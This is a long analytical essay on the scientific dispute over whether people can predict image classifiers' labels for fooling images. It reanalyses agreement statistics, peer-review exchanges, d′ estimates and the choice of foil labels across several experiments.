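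### A fairer comparison: ten classifiers and 200 people

AlexNet is certain about these images while people guess, partly because of how the images were made. The evolutionary search kept whatever raised AlexNet's confidence, and no search did the same for people. Nguyen and colleagues had found that even a second copy of AlexNet seldom gave the same label with near certainty.

The journal's reviewers recognized that if classifiers disagree with one another about fooling images as much as people disagree with classifiers, then people's disagreement with classifiers is not evidence that human vision works differently. They asked Dujmović and colleagues to show that classifiers differ less from each other than from people. In reply, the team added a fifth experiment, which used only images that fool many classifiers in the same way.

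Nguyen supplied 10,000 images from ten separate runs of the evolutionary algorithm. Dujmović and colleagues ran them through ten classifiers, from AlexNet to later designs such as GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and looked for images that at least nine of the ten gave the same label with high confidence. Dujmović removed any candidates that simply showed the object in the label. The final set had 20 images, with a median confidence of 92.61%.

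They then showed the 20 images to 200 people, with the machine label and three foils under each, so the chance level was 25%. Half of the people saw foils drawn at random from the labels of the other 19 images. The other half saw competitive foils, meaning labels for objects that share visible features with the picture. To find these, Dujmović and colleagues had asked 20 other people to write three labels of their own for each image. They used the answers to guide their choice of three labels from ImageNet's list, and left out any that were close in meaning to the machine label.

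With random foils, people matched the classifiers far more often than the 25% expected by chance. The group's mean was 1.87 standard deviations above 25%, based on the spread of individual people's scores. With competitive foils, the mean was 0.31 standard deviations below 25%, a small but statistically reliable shortfall. People were therefore no better than chance at choosing the classifiers' label from four plausible ones, even for images that nine or ten classifiers labeled alike.

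Dujmović and colleagues also calculated three probabilities for the version with competitive foils. Each is the share of matches among all possible pairs:

- Two classifiers gave an image the same label more than 90% of the time. With 45 pairs of classifiers and 20 images, this rests on 900 comparisons.
- A classifier and a person agreed about 10% of the time.
- Two people agreed with each other more often than a person agreed with a classifier.

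The figure for classifiers reflects how Dujmović and colleagues chose the 20 images, which they picked because the classifiers agreed on them. Their first experiment also used competitive foils, but they had not selected its ten images for agreement between classifiers. Two classifiers agreed more often on the 20 images than on those ten, while agreement between people and classifiers, and between one person and another, stayed much the same. Whatever makes an image fool more classifiers does not seem to make its label more obvious to people.

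The agreement between people is harder to interpret. Dujmović and colleagues plausibly take it as a sign that people see these images similarly to one another and differently from the classifiers. But the foils came from labels that other people had volunteered. If 20 people thought of a certain kind of object when they saw a picture, a later group will probably lean towards that object too, and this alone would raise agreement.

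The figure of 10% also doesn't fit a difference from chance of only 0.31 standard deviations. At least nine of the ten classifiers gave every image its machine label, so the agreement between people and classifiers should almost equal the rate at which people chose that label. A rate of about 10% would be some 15 points below chance. For that gap to equal 0.31 standard deviations, people's scores would need a standard deviation of more than 40 points, but scores that average 10% can't have one above about 30. The standard deviation was 11.67 points in the critics' first experiment, which had the same format. A similar spread here would put the mean at 21% or 22%, and the agreement between people and classifiers at about one in five.

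The difference matters because choosing the machine label 10% of the time would mean people were actively avoiding it, whereas at 21% it did nearly as well as the average rival. It did so even though the researchers had picked the rivals to suit human viewers and the classifiers' labels were not chosen with people in mind. The test statistics fit 21% better. If that figure is right, the machine label is one of several that people find reasonable, as the critics' account of narrowing and guessing predicts. A rate of 21% is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the label means nothing to people.

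### What this does to the transfer condition

Transfer was one of the conditions in Zhou and Firestone's knowable noise conjecture, and Nguyen came to think it matters. Firestone quotes him as writing that Zhou and Firestone's paper had strengthened his intuition that "humans can decipher very well those robust, and model-transferrable AXs" (adversarial examples).

Experiment 5 comes closest to testing this idea, and its result counts against it. If transfer marked out the images that people can decipher, choosing images that fool nine classifiers out of ten should have raised people's agreement, but it made no visible difference. Zhou and Firestone had also suggested that an image may transfer because it has some core feature of the object that people notice too. The classifiers clearly did detect something in common in these 20 images, but it did not lead people to the same label when good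 alternatives were on the screen.

The experiment doesn't refute the conjecture, partly because Dujmović's check removed images that plainly show their object. Removing them makes sense in a study of adversarial images, since they wouldn't fool people. But the conjecture is about what an attack tends to produce, and the removed images would have supported it best. The published methods don't give the number removed. If it was large, transferable images may be easier for people than the final 20 suggest.

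Dujmović and colleagues also didn't test whether the 20 images keep their labels after being rotated or rescaled, which the conjecture requires. It also requires that people judge the images to resemble their labels, but Zhou and Firestone don't say compared with what. People did judge that the images resembled their labels, and strongly, when the alternatives were random labels, but they didn't when other people had helped to suggest the alternatives. Zhou and Firestone would have to say which comparison they mean before any experiment could settle whether the conjecture is true.

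The reviewers also asked for a comparison between classifiers trained on separate sets of images. All ten classifiers in Experiment 5 had learned from ImageNet, so much of their agreement with each other may come from training on the same photographs. People learn to see from very different material, and Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged in the final paper that this difference might explain some of the poor agreement between people and classifiers.

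### The argument in the peer review

The journal, *eLife*, publishes the main review comments and the replies alongside its papers, and it named Firestone as one of the three reviewers. The comments concern the submitted draft, which did not yet include Experiment 5, so he has published no answer on transferable images.

Firestone's main argument is that he and Zhou only needed to show above-chance agreement. If someone claims that a diet is "totally" ineffective and a trial finds that 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if most of them lose only a pound. Similarly, if nearly everyone picks the machine label more often than chance, the images can't be "totally unrecognizable", however small each person's margin over chance. People don't have to prefer the machine label to all 999 others, only to find it more fitting than Nguyen and colleagues led readers to expect. Since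 the critics' own averages are above chance in all eight experiments, Firestone thinks they confirm his conclusion, and he writes that there is less disagreement than the critics suggest.

Dujmović and colleagues accept part of this. They reply that the reanalysis is consistent with the claim that the images are not all completely uninterpretable. But this would hardly have been news, because Nguyen and colleagues had already remarked that some of the images become recognisable once a person knows the label. They argue that the 2019 paper claimed more, and they quote its stronger phrases back at Firestone, including the one about "deeper features". In their view, above-chance agreement interested Zhou and Firestone as a sign that the human mind resembles the classifier.

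The dispute is over whether above-chance agreement is a sign that people and classifiers see alike. The critics answer that two fundamentally different systems can agree more often than chance. A crude program that compared only the average colour of a picture with the typical colour of each object would probably also beat chance when the wrong labels are chosen at random, but that wouldn't make it a good model of human vision. Firestone's diet example shows that a small effect can refute a claim of no effect, but it doesn't show what causes the effect. Whether people and classifiers see alike depends on what causes their agreement.

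Firestone suspected the critics of cherry-picking because they concentrated on the tests with 48 labels, which he and Zhou had designed to be hard, instead of the two-option test, where agreement was much higher. The critics replied that they had chosen the 48-label tests because those tests gave the most impressive results and came closest to the classifier's conditions. Both descriptions of the results are accurate, because agreement in the 48-label tests is lower but is a larger multiple of its chance level.

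Firestone won several changes in wording. The draft had called Zhou and Firestone's way of measuring agreement "statistically unsound", and the critics withdrew the phrase after all three reviewers asked for a milder tone. They also reworded a passage that could have led readers to think that people had given the machine's answer on nearly 90% of trials, when the figure was the share of people who scored above chance. Their abstract had said that it is easy to generate images with no agreement. After Firestone objected that most of the critics' experiments still found some, they wrote instead that there are "well-known methods" of generating such images, a claim that one of their experiments supports.

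### Which conclusions hold up

Firestone is right to reject the phrase "totally unrecognizable", and the critics' data show this as well as his own do. But the image-by-image results don't support the stronger claim in his and Zhou's abstract, that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide. Although people's answers carry some information about AlexNet's labels, the label people chose most often was not AlexNet's for three quarters of the images.

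The critics are also right that the agreement is weak and uneven. The best available explanation of the results is that people narrow the options and then guess, but the experiments support this only indirectly, because nobody recorded how people made their choices. The claim that the test produces the agreement needs a qualification too. Random foils help people guess correctly only if something in the picture points towards the right part of the list, as it did for more than half of the images.

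Dujmović and colleagues' broadest conclusion, that people and current classifiers categorise objects in "fundamentally different ways", goes further than this evidence. The reviewers had asked whether fooling images might be edge cases for a classifier that otherwise sorts pictures much as people do. Dujmović and colleagues answered that the classifier labels these images as confidently as ordinary ones, that there are countless such images, and that every classifier of this type is vulnerable to them. These are good reasons to take the failure seriously, and they show that classifiers can't tell a meaningless pattern from a photograph, which people do without effort. But they are little evidence of how similarly people and classifiers treat the photographs themselves.

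The 2019 paper by Dujmović and colleagues has some evidence on that difference. People rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%, and their ratings were far below the classifier's 99.6%. A classifier's confidence is not quite the same as a person's, but people could report that they were unsure, while AlexNet's score gave no sign of uncertainty.

Agreement based on superficial features may still reflect some real similarity between people and AlexNet. Dujmović and colleagues, who count colour and curvature as superficial, treat such agreement as no real similarity. But AlexNet may also rely on colour and curvature, perhaps in combinations that no person would find decisive. If so, people who choose "baseball" because some stitching is red are using part of what the classifier uses, and Zhou and Firestone's claim of a "meaningful degree of similarity" would be true in a limited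 sense. Dujmović and colleagues accept that superficial features play some role in human recognition. Neither group measured which features of the 48 images AlexNet was responding to.

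## How agreement should be counted

In Experiment 3a, 161 people chose from 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone counted the people who agreed with AlexNet more often than chance predicts and found that 88% did. Dujmović and colleagues averaged everyone's scores and found agreement on about 10% of trials. Both figures are correct and come from the same 7,728 answers.

A person who matches AlexNet's label on just two of 48 images counts as above chance, so the share of people above chance would be 100% even if everyone missed the other 46. The average person matched 4.86 images, or about one in ten. None of the 335 people in the two tests with 48 labels matched half or more of the images.

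### Mean agreement in all eight experiments

Dujmović and colleagues calculated the mean agreement for each experiment from Zhou and Firestone's public data.

| Experiment | Images and options | Mean agreement | Chance level | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | regular fooling images, 2 labels | 74.18% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | the same, classifier's first or second choice | 61.59% | 50% | 91% |
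| 3a | the same, 48 labels | 10.12% | 2.08% | 88% |
| 3b | the same, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 9.96% | 2.08% | 90% |
| 4 | static, 8 images | 28.97% | 12.5% | 81% |
| 5 | perturbed digits, 9 digits | 16% | 11.11% | 89% |
| 6 | photographs with a patch, 2 labels | 73.49% | 50% | 87% |
| 7 | textured 3D objects, 2 labels | 59.55% | 50% | 83% |

The share of people who beat chance, which Zhou and Firestone reported (last column), barely changes from row to row, but the margin over chance varies widely. People beat chance by 23 points on the photographs with a patch and by only 5 points on the digits, yet the share is slightly higher for the digits (89% against 87%).

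The share of people who finish above chance depends heavily on the number of trials. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment, each person judged 100 digits, and about 89% of people finished above chance. That is the share we would expect if everyone had the same small advantage and matched the classifier 16% of the time in the long run. Over nine digits, only about 61% of the same people would finish above chance. A longer test therefore produces a higher share above chance even if nobody is better at the task, so shares from tests of different lengths are hard to compare.

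### What blindfolded people would score

A share above chance also needs a baseline. Readers will probably assume that half of a group of random guessers would land above chance, but with 48 labels this isn't so. Dujmović and colleagues worked out the figure for people who answer all 48 trials blindfolded. The probability that such a person matches AlexNet exactly k times is

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

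where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 48. The formula gives these shares of blindfolded people:

| Matches with AlexNet | Share of blindfolded people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% |
| 1 | 37.2% |
| 2 | 18.6% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% |

Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with AlexNet. They also counted half of the people with one match, because one match is exactly the chance level. If everyone guessed at random, this method would count about 45% of people as agreeing (26.4% plus half of 37.2%).

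Splitting the ties is a reasonable rule. The result falls below 50% because more guessers get no matches than get two or more. In a test with two options, the distribution of matches is symmetrical, so the same rule gives 50%.

In the first draft they submitted, Dujmović and colleagues complained that readers could easily misinterpret a statistic that treats 45% as chance. In his signed review, Firestone agreed that he and Zhou could have been clearer, but rightly pointed out that the correction helps his side, because a reader who assumed a baseline of 50% would have thought 88% less impressive than it is. The blindfolded calculation shows that the scale starts at 45%, which doesn't cast doubt on whether people beat chance. A figure near 90% is about four fifths of the way from guessing to the top of the scale, but the scale doesn't measure how often people agree.

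The share of images on which people agree with a network can be well above zero even if everyone guesses. Dujmović and colleagues objected in 2019 that about four people in 200 would pick any given label by chance, so an image counted as agreed once five people had picked AlexNet's label. Zhou and Firestone kept 161 people in Experiment 3a, which lowers the threshold to four. If all 161 had guessed at random, about 43% of the images would still have met it, compared with the 79% that did.

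### Firestone's defence of counting people

Firestone also uses the diet analogy to make an argument about statistics. A researcher who tests a diet can measure the average weight loss or count the people who lost any weight. If a few people lose a great deal, the average can hide that most gained a little. The count would reveal this, but it wouldn't show how much anyone lost. Firestone thinks both methods are valid and best used together.

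In Experiment 3a, mean agreement was small, at 10%, but 88% of people finished above chance, so most people contributed to it. The mean alone doesn't show this, because it could also have been 10% if a few people were good at the task and the rest guessed. In that case, far fewer than 88% would have finished above chance.

Firestone's other reply concerns a stricter way of counting. The critics' draft tested whether each person's score was above chance at the 5% significance level. In Experiment 3a, 57.76% of people passed, which the draft described as a drop from 88%. Firestone objected that this was not a drop, because the baseline had changed too. About 45% of people who guessed would pass the original test, but only 5% (or even 2.5%) would pass the new one. He considered 57.76% against 5% to be, if anything, more impressive than 88% against 50%.

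The baseline is even lower than he allowed. Matches come in whole numbers, and a person needs at least four for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The table for blindfolded guessers shows that only 1.8% of them get that many. So 93 of the 161 people passed a test that about three would have passed by guessing.

The critics deleted the paragraph and its table, and rewrote the section to say that Zhou and Firestone's method is suitable for testing whether agreement is above chance, and mean agreement for measuring how much agreement there is. This seems the right way to settle the matter.

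### The blog reanalysis of April 2019

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* had already applied the stricter test to most of the experiments a few weeks after the original paper came out. It calculated a confidence interval for every person and every image, and counted only those whose whole interval lay above chance. The table compares its results with the published ones. The last column isn't in the post but follows from its code.

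| Experiment | People, published | People, stricter test | Images, published | Images, stricter test | Matches a person needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 81.2% | 94% | 85.4% | 32 of 48 |
| 2 | 91% | 31.3% | 71% | 54.2% | 32 of 48 |
| 3a | 88% | 47.4% | 79% | 60.4% | 4 of 48 |
| 4 | 81% | 8.4% | 100% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| 5 | 89% | 15.1% | 73% | not given | 21 of 100 |
| 7 | 83% | 16.3% | 78% | 44.3% | 37 of 53 |

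The blogger reports qualitatively the same results for Experiment 3b as for 3a. The blogger says Experiment 6, which used the patches, "seems solid", but complains that the patches look exactly like the objects in their labels.

The people column drops sharply mostly because the passing threshold is high. In Experiment 2, the average participant matched AlexNet on 29.56 of 48 images but needed 32 to pass. In Experiment 7, the average was 31.56 of 53 objects and the threshold was 37.

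The post describes its intervals as 95% intervals, but the code uses that level only for Experiments 1 to 3b and uses 99% from Experiment 4 onwards. The 99% intervals are wider, so it is harder for a person's matches to count as above chance. This matters for the static images because each person had only eight trials. A person needed five matches at the 99% level, compared with four at the 95% level, and the average was 2.32.

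Of the 167 people, 14 (8.4%) matched the network on at least five of eight trials. A guesser would do this only about once in 800 attempts, so luck would produce 0.2 such scores on average in a group that size. The post calls the 8.4% figure "exceptionally troubling" for Zhou and Firestone because it holds that accuracy per person matters and accuracy per image does not. But if all 167 people had a true matching rate of 29%, the group's mean, only about 5% of them would reach five matches, because eight trials are too few to tell a modest ability from luck in one person. A low pass rate is therefore to be expected if people have a modest ability, and is not a sign that they were guessing.

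A reviewer for *eLife* raised, in general terms, a problem that affects the static images. If people use each option only once, as in a matching puzzle, their answers are not independent, and the usual formula for guessers is slightly wrong. The effect is minor with 48 items but larger with eight. Someone who assigns the eight images to the eight labels at random, one each, gets five or more matches about once in 280 attempts. Among 167 people guessing this way, fewer than one would still be expected to do so.

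The blogger's figure for Experiment 3a is 47.4%, about ten points below the 57.76% in the critics' draft, although both used the same data and the same four-match requirement. This is probably because the blogger's code, in every experiment except Experiment 4, includes the people whom Zhou and Firestone excluded for answering too fast. Ninety-three people are 57.76% of 161 and 47.4% of 196, so the two analyses probably found the same 93 people and divided by different totals. The blogger's overall agreement rates for Experiments 2 and 7, 60.6% and 58.9%, are also slightly below the critics' means, as one would expect if the data still included some careless responses.

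The blogger plotted which digit people chose for each image and concluded that "everyone just said everything was an 8". On this view, the machine label beat chance only because people rarely chose any other digit.

A preference for answering 8 can't fully explain the agreement between people and the classifier. If everyone had always answered 8, no image with any other machine label could have beaten the chance level of one in nine, and 73 of the 100 images did. The preference doesn't raise average agreement either, provided that the classifier's labels are spread evenly over the digits, because people lose on the other images what they gain on the ones labelled 8. If 8 took a large share of the answers to an image and more than a ninth still matched the machine label, people must have chosen that label more often than most of the other digits. But a figure like 73% reveals little about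 what people were doing, because on many of these images they chose the classifier's label more often than chance but chose another digit even more often.

### One scale for all eight experiments

Mean agreement rates are hard to compare across experiments because the rate expected by chance depends on the number of options, which was two for the 74% result and 48 for the 10% result. Neither group put the eight results on a common scale, so the figures below are new calculations from the critics' means.

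A common correction for guessing is

corrected agreement = (mean agreement − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Agreement can be corrected for chance with the formula (observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for complete agreement. For Experiment 1 the result is (0.7418 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 48%. For Experiment 3a it is (0.1012 − 0.0208) / (1 − 0.0208), or 8%.

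The formula assumes that a person either knows the machine label or picks at random. If so, people in Experiment 1 knew the label for 48% of the images and guessed the rest. Experiment 3a used the same images, so people there should have known about as many and, with a few lucky guesses, matched AlexNet on 49% of trials. But they matched it on 10%, so the assumption is wrong, and the corrected figures aren't comparable between tests with different numbers of options.

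Signal detection theory gives a better measure of agreement. Psychologists use it to measure how well people can tell things apart, separately from the demands of a particular test. The theory assumes that each label on the screen gives a person an impression of how well it fits the image, and that the strength of this impression varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. The curve for foil labels is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for the machine label has the same width but is shifted up by an amount called d′ ("d-prime"). The person picks the label that gives the strongest impression. A d′ of 0 means that, on average, the machine label seems to fit no better than a foil.

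With two options, the person matches the classifier whenever the machine label's impression beats that of one foil. The difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of √2, which gives

P(match, 2 options) = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The mean of 74.18% corresponds to x = 0.649, and multiplying by √2 gives a d′ of 0.92. With m options the machine label has to beat m − 1 foils at once, and the formula becomes

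P(match, m options) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The strongest of 47 random impressions typically lies about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, so a machine label with a head start of 0.92 usually loses. A d′ of 0.92 predicts agreement of 11.7% with 48 options, and the observed mean was 10.12%.

| Experiment | Corrected agreement | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.92 |
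| 2 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 3a | 8% | 0.82 |
| 3b | 8% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.26 |
| 6 | 47% | 0.89 |
| 7 | 19% | 0.34 |

Experiments 1, 3a and 3b all used the same 48 images and drew their foils from the same 48 labels. By the corrected measure, agreement was six times as strong in Experiment 1 as in the other two, but d′ was similar in all three. The 46 additional foils are enough to produce nearly all of the fall from 74% to 10%, so people need not have become much worse at the task.

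Firestone suspected that the critics had cherry-picked the tests with 48 labels. But the 74% and the critics' 10% indicate about the same strength of agreement, so neither side can use its figure to dispute the other's. Both correspond to a machine label that leads a random foil by a little less than one standard deviation. This advantage is real but modest, and d′ doesn't reach 1 in any experiment.

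The remaining shortfall, from a predicted 11.7% to 10.12%, is probably more than noise, though not by much, because Zhou and Firestone's confidence interval for the 74% gives predictions between about 10.8% and 12.8%. Firestone remarked that people answered too quickly to have read all 48 labels, which would account for a gap of this size.

The d′ in Experiment 2 is less than half that in Experiment 1, although only the foils changed. The digits and the 3D objects also have low d′ values, so the attack that Zhou and Firestone called one of the most advanced is among those whose labels people found hardest to predict.

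### How far to trust the d′ figures

The calculation depends on three assumptions, and none of them is quite true of these experiments.

The assumption of equal difficulty fails most clearly, because agreement varied enormously between images. Suppose that, with two options, people guessed at random on half of the images and agreed with AlexNet 98.4% of the time on the other half. Their mean would still be 74.2%, but with 48 options they would match AlexNet on about 39% of trials, because they would still get about three quarters of the easy images right. Uneven difficulty therefore raises the prediction well above what people achieved. This result is also evidence against an extreme version of the idea that people recognise some pictures outright and have no idea about the rest.

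The formula assumes that a person's impressions of different labels are independent, but someone who sees rows of small rectangles will find both "computer keyboard" and "remote control" more plausible. Foils whose plausibility rises and falls together act partly like a single option, which should also make choosing among 48 options a little easier than the formula implies.

The assumption of equal variance probably errs in the other direction. Some foils suit a given picture far better than others, so impressions of foils may well vary more than impressions of the machine label. A strong rival to the machine label would then be rare when the experimenter draws one foil at random but almost certain to appear when all 48 labels are shown, which would lower agreement in the longer test.

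These errors are in opposite directions, so the close match between 11.7% and 10.12% is partly luck and doesn't confirm the model. It is safer to conclude only that we should expect a large drop in mean agreement when the number of options goes from two to 48, even if people's ability stays the same.

The calculation is less certain when extended to AlexNet's full list of 1,000 labels. A d′ of 0.92 then predicts a match on about 1.4% of trials, compared with 0.1% by chance. The real figure would probably be lower, because ImageNet contains many labels that are hard to tell apart, and random draws from a varied set of 48 seldom put two such labels together. The estimate supports both the critics' view that people would rarely choose AlexNet's label under AlexNet's conditions and Firestone's view that they would do so many times more often than guessers.

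### Error consistency

Counting agreement is also a problem when researchers compare people with classifiers on ordinary pictures. Two systems that are each right 96% of the time will be both right or both wrong on most pictures, whatever method each uses. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposes a measure called error consistency, which removes this automatic agreement and leaves the part that depends on the individual pictures.

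They begin with the share of trials on which two observers are both right or both wrong, which they call the observed overlap. Next they work out the overlap that two unrelated observers with the same accuracies would have. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, this expected overlap is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the observed overlap corrected for the expected one:

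κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

This has the same form as the correction for guessing. Geirhos and colleagues took it from Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare two people's answers to a questionnaire. A κ of 0 means that the observers err on the same pictures no more often than expected by chance, and a positive κ means that they do so more often.

In one test, people correctly named 75% of black object silhouettes on average, and the classifiers named 54%. The overlap expected by chance is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46, or 52%. If a person and a classifier were both right or both wrong on 64% of the silhouettes, κ would be (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.25, although 64% might sound like substantial agreement. For two observers who are each 96% accurate, the overlap expected by chance is 92%.

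Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the observer chose from 16 categories such as car, dog or chair. Besides the silhouettes, the pictures included line drawings and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three sets, the classifiers' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were, even though people were more accurate. κ between people and classifiers was close to zero for the line drawings and for the images with conflicting shape and texture.

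This is stronger evidence of a difference between people and classifiers than low mean agreement on fooling images, because the pictures showed recognisable objects and nobody had evolved them to suit one network. The classifiers' consistency with one another is weaker evidence, because all sixteen had trained on the same photographs, as had the ten in the critics' test of images that fool many classifiers.

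Researchers can't apply error consistency directly to fooling images because it requires every answer to be right or wrong, and a golden blob has no right answer. They can instead calculate how often a person and a classifier choose the same label for the same image, then subtract the agreement expected from their general preferences for certain labels. In the digit test, this would account for the popularity of 8, whereas a fixed baseline of one in nine is suitable only if the classifier used every digit equally often.

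Geirhos and colleagues also point out that the sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort always return the same list although they work differently. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. Likewise, in the eight experiments, a d′ above zero shows that people's choices are related to the classifier's labels, but no d′, however high, could show that people reach those labels in the way the classifier does.

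## Which wrong labels are offered

Zhou and Firestone's first two experiments used the same 48 images with two labels under each. Only the wrong label changed, from a random one to AlexNet's second choice, and d′ fell from 0.92 to 0.42. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people do well with random wrong labels because they are easy to rule out, so they looked for wrong labels that people couldn't rule out.

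### One orange curve, four labels

One of the 48 images contains a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labels it "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. Someone who notices only that something is orange and curved would still choose "volcano" if the other labels were "penguin", "computer keyboard" and "crossword puzzle", because none of those fits. That person would then agree with AlexNet.

Dujmović and colleagues chose "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives to "volcano" because an orange curve suits all four labels. With these options, a person who notices the same orange curve can only guess, and will agree with AlexNet one time in four.

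If k of the three foils fit what the person noticed, the chance of picking the machine label is 1/(k + 1). Where each foil fits with probability q, independently of the others, the average over many trials is

P(match) = (1 − (1 − q)⁴) / 4q

This gives 86% if one foil in ten fits, 47% if half fit, and 25% if they all do. A person's agreement with the classifier can therefore fall by about 60 points even though their eyesight, effort and knowledge stay the same.

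Replacing random foils with competitive ones would hardly affect someone who recognised the object. Most people would pick "chain-link fence" for the fence image whatever other labels were offered. Competitive foils can therefore separate people who recognised the object from people who only noticed a feature that many objects share, a distinction that random foils reveal poorly.

### What happened when the foils changed

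Dujmović and colleagues used ten of the 48 images in their Experiment 1. They told the reviewers that they drew the images at random and then checked for any that plainly show their object, such as the fence. They also checked that the ten were not unusually hard. In Zhou and Firestone's "What is this?" test, people had matched AlexNet on 7.87% of trials for these images and 9.96% for the full set, a difference that was not statistically significant.

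Two groups of 100 people saw the ten images with four labels under each, so chance was 25%. For one group, the three wrong labels were drawn at random from Zhou and Firestone's 48 labels. For the other, the researchers picked three competitive wrong labels from ImageNet's full list that seemed to share a visible feature with the image, avoiding close relatives of the machine label. The "baseball" image, for instance, had "parallel bars" as a wrong label but not "basketball".

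| Foils | Mean agreement | Standard deviation across people | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 49.8% | 16.02 points | 0.83 |
| competitive | 28.5% | 11.67 points | 0.13 |

The d′ values are new calculations from the two means, using the formula for choices among several options. The value for random foils is close to the one from Zhou and Firestone's data, so the ten images and the new participants seem to have been typical. With competitive foils, most of the machine label's advantage disappeared.

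The spread of scores suggests that people were not just guessing, although their average of 28.5% looks like guessing. If people had picked the machine label 28.5% of the time on every image, chance alone would have given their scores over ten trials a standard deviation of 14.3 points. The actual figure was 11.67. Scores vary less when some images are much easier than others, because an image that nearly everyone gets right or wrong adds little to the differences between people. To produce the observed spread, the share of people who picked the machine label must have varied across the ten images with a standard deviation of about 26 points.

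Two images at 80% and eight at 16% would produce roughly these numbers, though other combinations would too. People seem to have preferred one of the foils on most images, and on a few they often chose the machine label even over foils that the researchers had picked to beat it. So they were probably not choosing among four equally good labels, as the imaginary viewer of the orange curve was.

### Why the classifier's second choice may be an easy foil

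Zhou and Firestone had already tried offering a wrong label that should be harder to reject, the one AlexNet ranked second. Dujmović and colleagues object that AlexNet gave its first choice more than 99% of its confidence, leaving less than 1% for the other 999 labels combined. "Pretzel", for example, was never a close competitor to "bagel" for AlexNet, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be the most tempting wrong answer for a person.

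AlexNet's low confidence in its second choice is not, by itself, much of an argument against using that label as a foil. Softmax turns modest gaps between scores into enormous gaps between confidences, and a label with 0.5% confidence may still have outscored 998 others. The second choice is a doubtful foil because AlexNet selected it. A label that AlexNet ranks highly is a hard foil for people only if they also find it plausible, and whether they do is the question in dispute.

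The results mostly support the critics on this point. AlexNet's second choice was harder to reject than a random label, so its ranking carries some information about what people find plausible. But the competitive foils were harder still, with a d′ of 0.13 against 0.42. The two tests used different numbers of images and foils, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap this large makes it hard to maintain Zhou and Firestone's conclusion that people had appreciated "deeper features". People who had noticed such features in the volcano image should have been able to tell that its label was "volcano" rather than "table lamp".

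### Foils picked by eye

Firestone objects in his review that the experiment was "almost a form of 'double-dipping'", because the researchers picked the foils that looked right to them and then found that other people agreed.

This is a serious objection, because picking foils in this way nearly guarantees a fall in agreement. Even if people thought AlexNet's label suited an image better than 99% of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, ten labels would still suit it as well or better, and the researchers needed only three. People chose a random foil over AlexNet's label about a quarter of the time, so perhaps 250 of the labels would suit a typical image at least as well as AlexNet's. A fall in agreement therefore can't show whether AlexNet's label ranks 11th out of 1,000 or 300th.

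Dujmović and colleagues accept the danger and say they reduced it by leaving out labels close in meaning to the machine label, such as "acoustic guitar" for an "electric guitar" image. That was a sensible precaution, but the worry is about foils that look right rather than foils with similar meanings. Firestone also asked whether leaving out "basketball" had helped the critics' case, because nobody would mistake one ball for the other by sight. He may be right about the balls, but leaving out "acoustic guitar" clearly made the test easier, and there is no sign that the rule favoured one side overall.

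The critics claim only that agreement would be much lower if people could see all 1,000 labels than it is with random foils, and that people "cannot clearly identify a single category" from images that AlexNet labels with 99% confidence. They don't say that agreement would be close to chance. This narrower conclusion holds despite the objection because, regardless of how the researchers found "lighter" and "table lamp", both labels were also on AlexNet's list, and AlexNet gave them almost no confidence.

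In their later experiment on images that fool many classifiers, 20 outsiders supplied ideas for the foils, and agreement was again near chance. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the three researchers' own taste in foils, but people still chose the foils for other people, which is what Firestone objected to.

### Agreement above chance

The objection to this experiment that Firestone calls most crucial is that 28.5% is still reliably above 25% (p = 0.0034). The difference amounts to about one extra match for every three people who each judged ten images. The test accounts for variation between people but not for the choice of images or foils, and with the later set of competitive foils agreement fell slightly below 25%.

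He could have made a better argument, which is that 25% is the wrong baseline. Someone who clicks without looking would score 25%, but a machine label that has nothing to do with the image should score far lower when an experimenter has chosen the foils to fit. If AlexNet had labelled the orange curve "penguin", hardly anyone would have picked that over "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", and agreement on that image would have been close to zero. A score around 25% therefore means that the machine label fits the image about as well as labels selected by eye for that purpose.

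This supports Firestone's modest claim that the labels aren't arbitrary. It doesn't support the claim that people can predict them, because a person who must choose between four labels and matches the classifier about 25% of the time does about as well as random guessing.

### Labels that people may not know

Some of ImageNet's labels are obscure. In another of the critics' experiments, people rarely chose "lesser panda" for an image with a red patch in the middle. Firestone suggested that people may not know what a lesser panda is, and predicted that they would have done better if the label had been "red panda", ImageNet's other name for the same animal.

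Dujmović and colleagues answer that people also did badly with familiar labels such as "cheetah", "stopwatch" and "soccer ball", and that anyone who knows what a panda is could tell it from a centipede. The first point is convincing, but the second isn't, because someone who thinks of an ordinary black-and-white panda has a good reason to reject an image with a red patch. Dujmović and colleagues also say that if the word "red" did raise agreement, it would support their own explanation that people match colours. That is fair, although the word would also have told people something about the animal that AlexNet had learned from photographs.

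Unfamiliar words can't account for the result of Experiment 1. Both groups saw the same ten images with the same machine labels, so an obscure machine label would have lowered agreement in both and could not have produced the 21-point gap between them. An obscure foil would have raised agreement, since people tend to avoid words they don't know. In some of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone showed five photographs beside each label, a simple remedy that would have suited Experiment 1 too.

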